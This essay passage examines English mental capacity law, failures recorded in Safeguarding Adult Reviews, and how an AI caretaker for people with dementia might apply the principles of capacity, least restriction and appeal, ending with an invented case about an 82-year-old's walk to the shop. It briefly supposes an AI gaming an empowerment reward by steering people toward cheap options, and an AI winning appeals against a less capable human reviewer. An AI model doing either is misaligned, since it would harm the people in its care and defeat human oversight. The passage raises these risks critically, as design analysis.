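Some people have died after carers misapplied these principles. In England, a local safeguarding board must commission a review when an adult with care needs has died or been seriously harmed through abuse or neglect and there is concern about how agencies worked together. The Local Government Association's *Second national analysis of Safeguarding Adult Reviews* covers 652 reviews completed between April 2019 and March 2023, involving 861 people, 82 percent of whom had died. Sixty percent of the reviews featured self-neglect, in which people stop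 looking after their health, hygiene or home, up from 45 percent in the previous analysis.

Preston-Shoot, Braye and colleagues studied 229 of the reports closely for *Second national analysis of safeguarding adult reviews*. In 58 percent, the reviewers criticised how staff dealt with mental capacity. Some services "walked away" once they had decided a person had capacity, without asking whether the person could keep themselves safe. Staff took the principle about unwise decisions to mean they could not interfere, and described self-neglect, drug use, sex work and alcohol dependence as a "lifestyle choice". One adult lived in a filthy, unsafe house with no water, electricity or heating, and staff became so used to it that nobody treated it as urgent. One man with a head injury and alcohol dependence was at times told to "just stop drinking".

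Respecting a person's choice to go without help also costs less than providing it. Bartlett reports that the Lords committee had found services using the presumption of capacity to excuse poor care or none, especially when the supposed choice saved the provider money. Preston-Shoot and colleagues describe agencies that closed a case after one missed appointment, or sent a letter warning that they would close it unless the person got in touch within seven days. Someone too ill to open the post may then appear to have refused help.

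A capacity test that relies on conversation can also miss a lack of executive capacity, which is the ability to carry out a decision when the time comes. Someone with a brain injury may explain well why he must eat and take his insulin, and then do neither. *Mental Capacity, Self-Neglect, and Adult Safeguarding Practices* suggests that self-neglect may develop through a series of "non-decisions". A man who has not washed for a year may never have chosen to stop washing. Alcohol Change UK (2019) looked at 11 reviews, including four about men who had lost their jobs, lived alone and lost contact with their families, and whose deaths were related to self-neglect and refusing care.

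A serious objection to the dignity of risk is that it gives an overworked service a respectable reason to do nothing, and the people most likely to suffer have nobody to complain for them.

### What defenders of the principles can answer

Staff misreading the law is at most a partial explanation. An unwise decision can be a reason to assess capacity, and under the Care Act 2014 a council must assess an adult at risk of abuse or neglect even if the adult refuses. If trained professionals keep misreading a rule in the same direction, the people who wrote it should change its wording or the incentives around it.

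When someone refuses help, services can respect the refusal and still keep in touch. Preston-Shoot and colleagues praise workers who met people in cafes, started with whatever practical help the person would accept, and kept coming back. *Hope springs* describes two cases of self-neglect that had good outcomes when workers followed the evidence, but two cases can't show how often that happens.

The reviews also cannot show whether the principles led to more deaths overall. Arrowsmith and Catherall cite estimates of 116 to 211 cases of self-neglect per 100,000 people. If those rates hold in England, between about 66,000 and 120,000 people there neglect themselves, while there were 390 reviews over four years. Reviewers see cases that went badly, and they know the outcome when they judge the decisions. No board automatically investigates when a woman spends her last three years needlessly locked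 indoors.

Many of these failures come from treating capacity as all or nothing. *A Value-Neutral Understanding of Capacity* describes the law's approach as a cliff edge, because people found to have capacity decide everything about a treatment, while people found to lack it may decide nothing. Services then tend to either leave people alone or take over. Most of the people in the reviews needed something in between, such as a worker to go with them to the appointment.

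### An exact account of assistance

Developers of an AI caretaker would have to turn these principles into behaviour that they can specify and test. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, offer a starting point, a mathematical model of assistance based on the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach. In simplified notation,

b = f(x; s, c).

Here x is a person's resources, c is their characteristics, s is their social conditions, and f is the way they use what they have. The result, b, is what the person manages to do and be. Their freedom is the set of every b they could achieve.

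Suppose an AI starts ordering an old woman's groceries. Her resources increase, and at first so does her freedom, because she can still walk to the shop. If she stops walking, her legs weaken, which lowers c. A year later the shop may be out of her reach, even though she never decided to give it up. A system that counted only her resources would record an improvement throughout.

London and Heidari think that people are entitled to a basic minimum in each sphere of life and should set their own priorities beyond it. They reject combining everything that matters to a person into a single measure. On their view, an AI could not justify leaving somebody without company because she is safe. They also warn designers against automating compliance with their criteria, so the model is better used as a checklist than as something for the AI to maximise.

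### Judging one decision at a time

An AI caretaker should never store a general judgment that a person "lacks capacity". For each risky decision, it could explain the choice simply, then ask the person to say in their own words what might go wrong and what they would do then. If the answers were muddled, it could try again with pictures, or in the morning when the person is more alert. It would record the result as applying only to that decision on that day.

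Even a fairly accurate test would do harm if the AI acted on it automatically. Suppose that people make 1,000 decisions to go out, and have capacity for 950 of them. If the test catches 90 percent of the decisions made without capacity and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others, it raises

0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 950 = 45 + 95 = 140

alarms, of which 95, or about two thirds, are false. These numbers are invented, but the same thing will happen whenever incapacity is uncommon. An alarm should therefore lead to more help and a human assessment before anybody restricts the person.

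Bartlett's worry about belief applies even more strongly to an AI caretaker. If an AI treated disbelief in its forecasts as a failure to understand them, everyone who doubted it would lose the right to overrule it. The AI should instead ask why the person disagrees. A woman who says the forecast is wrong because the road now has a crossing has weighed the information better than the AI has.

The opposite error is to accept a fluent answer from someone who can't act on it. The AI could compare what people say with what they then do, and offer practical help when the two repeatedly differ. It should also keep offering help after a refusal, even though an AI company, like an overstretched council, saves money whenever it can record that a user declined.

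### Restricting as little as possible

To choose the least restrictive option, an AI would first need a list of options that includes doing nothing. It could then rule out those that leave too much danger and, from the rest, choose the one that restricts the person least. Somebody still has to decide how much danger is too much, and it should be the person themselves if they have the capacity to make that decision.

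Researchers have tried to give AI a general reason to leave people their options. In "AvE: Assistance via Empowerment" (2020), Yuqing Du and colleagues rewarded an assistant for increasing a person's empowerment, so that it could help without first working out the person's goal. Formally, empowerment is the greatest mutual information between a person's actions and future states, a measure of how much the actions influence what happens next:

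E = max I(action; future state),

where the maximum is over all the ways the person might choose their actions. When every action has a certain outcome, this equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. A man who can get to eight places has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the AI locks the front door and leaves him four rooms, he has 2 bits and the AI loses reward. Du and colleagues found that this kind of help improved people's performance in a simulated game of landing a spacecraft.

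The measure does not account for how much each option is worth. If the AI locked the front door and unlocked four cupboards, the man would again have eight places to go and the AI would get its full reward. Having a companion follow him everywhere would not reduce the reward either, though he might hate being followed. London and Heidari's model helps because it counts only ways of living that belong to some plausible life plan. A developer could ask the man which places matter to him and weight those heavily, but his answers would go out of date, and the AI could increase its reward by steering him towards options that are easy to provide.

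Munby's order also suggests that when an AI blocks something that matters to a person, it should have to offer another way to get it, as the local authority did with the hotel room.

### Giving help back and noticing losses

An AI that prompts a man through the steps of making soup could leave out a prompt each time he manages a step unaided, following the assist-as-needed rule used in rehabilitation robots. It should first ask whether he wants to cook. Seymour, Binns and colleagues note in *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (2022) that even considerate help can imply that someone is incapable, as when a person guides a blind man without asking.

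In dementia, skills usually decline over time, so the AI will often have to add help rather than fade it. If it were slow to restore its prompts, a policy meant to build skill would leave someone to handle a hot pan without help. Fading help also conflicts with the interests of a company that earns more when people use its product more. Developers could switch off the help for a day, in safe conditions, to see how users manage.

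Those checks would also reveal lost function. An AI should track this as carefully as injuries, so that it does not repeat the mistake of hospitals that prevented falls by keeping patients in bed. It could record how far a person walks, which tasks they finish alone and how often they see friends, and ask them every month what they have stopped doing and whether they mind. A family could then see from a report that their father had no falls but had not left the house for three weeks.

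Someone with a progressive illness will lose function even with the best care, and one person's records can't show what would have happened with more or less protection. Developers would need to compare groups who receive different levels of protection, ideally assigned at random. Measuring decline also requires monitoring, which many people dislike. Some could reasonably prefer less of it, even if their decline then goes unrecorded.

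### An appeal to somebody else

English law lets people object to decisions made for them by complaining or going to the Court of Protection. East Sussex County Council's *A guide to the Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains that someone who lacks capacity and has no family or friends must have an independent advocate before others decide on serious medical treatment or a long stay in a care home. Bartlett reports that the Lords committee wanted these advocates to do more but noticed a conflict of interest, because the bodies that hire advocates are often the ones whose decisions the advocates challenge.

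Whenever an AI caretaker refuses or restricts something, it should explain why in plain words and offer to connect the person with a human who can reverse the decision. Neither the AI company nor the relative who pays for the service should choose or pay that reviewer directly. During the appeal, the person's choice should stand if the danger is small or reversible. If the danger is grave, the restriction could stay in place, but for hours rather than weeks.

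Many of the people who most need to appeal a restriction won't do so. Someone like the woman in Meng's study who did whatever she was told might never appeal. Each restriction should therefore expire unless a reviewer renews it, and reviewers should also visit a random sample of people who have not complained. A reviewer who fears blame may still approve every restriction. If the reviewer sees only the AI's log, an AI much cleverer than the reviewer could win every appeal, whether or not it was right.

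### A walk to the shop

Ruth, an invented example, is 82, has mild dementia and lives alone with an AI caretaker that can talk to her, sense when the front door opens and ring her daughter. She wants to walk by herself to the shop, which is ten minutes away across one busy road. Last month she got lost on the way home.

The AI first finds out what she wants, as DIGNITY's coaches teach nursing home staff to do. She likes to buy a newspaper and talk to the shopkeeper, and she wants to go without her daughter because "it's my walk". She doesn't need groceries, so a delivery wouldn't replace the trip.

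The AI then asks what could go wrong. Ruth says she might lose her way again. She got lost last time, she says, because workmen had closed the footpath, and next time she would go back to the shop and ask. She knows the road is dangerous and describes where she crosses. Her answers are good evidence that she has capacity for this decision, whatever her score on a memory test. Because people can describe a plan but fail to carry it out, the AI suggests that a neighbour follow a few steps behind her on three walks, and Ruth agrees. She crosses the road safely each time and corrects the one wrong turn she takes.

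Suppose she would take 200 walks a year and get lost on one in 50, or four times a year. One in 50 of those episodes ends in serious harm if nobody knows she is missing, and one in 200 if somebody soon goes to look for her. Traffic and falls add 0.02 serious harms a year if she walks alone and 0.01 if she has a companion.

| Arrangement | Serious harms expected per year | What Ruth gives up |
|---|---|---|
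| Alone, with no device | 4/50 + 0.02 = 0.10 | Nothing |
| Alone, with a watch that alerts her daughter if she is not home in an hour | 4/200 + 0.02 = 0.04 | Some privacy |
| With a companion every time | 0.01 | Going alone, and going when she likes |
| Delivery | 0 on the route | The walk, the exercise and the shopkeeper |

Because Ruth has capacity for this decision, she may choose any of these. The AI can tell her that the watch removes more than half of the danger, and recommend it. If she says no, she goes without it, and the AI raises it again after a few weeks or when something changes, rather than every morning. If she says yes but keeps leaving the watch on the bedside table, she has forgotten it rather than refused it, and a reminder by her shoes would help.

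If she lacked capacity, the AI or her daughter would have to look for the least restrictive way to keep her from harm when she gets lost. That might well be the watch again. She would take the same walk in both cases, but she could insist on leaving the watch at home only if she had capacity.

Ruth's daughter is frightened and asks the AI to keep the front door locked. The AI should refuse. Even if Ruth had given her daughter a lasting power of attorney for her care, the daughter could use it only for decisions that Ruth could not make herself. The AI explains this, shows her the figures and offers both women the number of an independent reviewer. It also asks the daughter what she fears most. She says the road, so the three agree on a longer route with a pedestrian crossing.

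At first the watch gives Ruth directions at each turn. It stops prompting her at a turn after she has made it unaided five times, and starts again if she goes wrong there. Each month the AI reports how often she went out, how far she walked, and any falls or wrong turns, and asks her if she still enjoys the walks.

The following winter, Ruth twice steps into the road without looking, and she can no longer explain the danger. The AI asks for a person to assess only her ability to decide about walking near the road, and leaves her in charge of her meals, money and visitors. The assessor concludes that she can no longer weigh the risk. A neighbour who walks his dog past her house each morning offers to go with her. Ruth complains that he talks too much, so the reviewer asks the shopkeeper's son to take two of the days and sets a date to review whether she still needs either of them.
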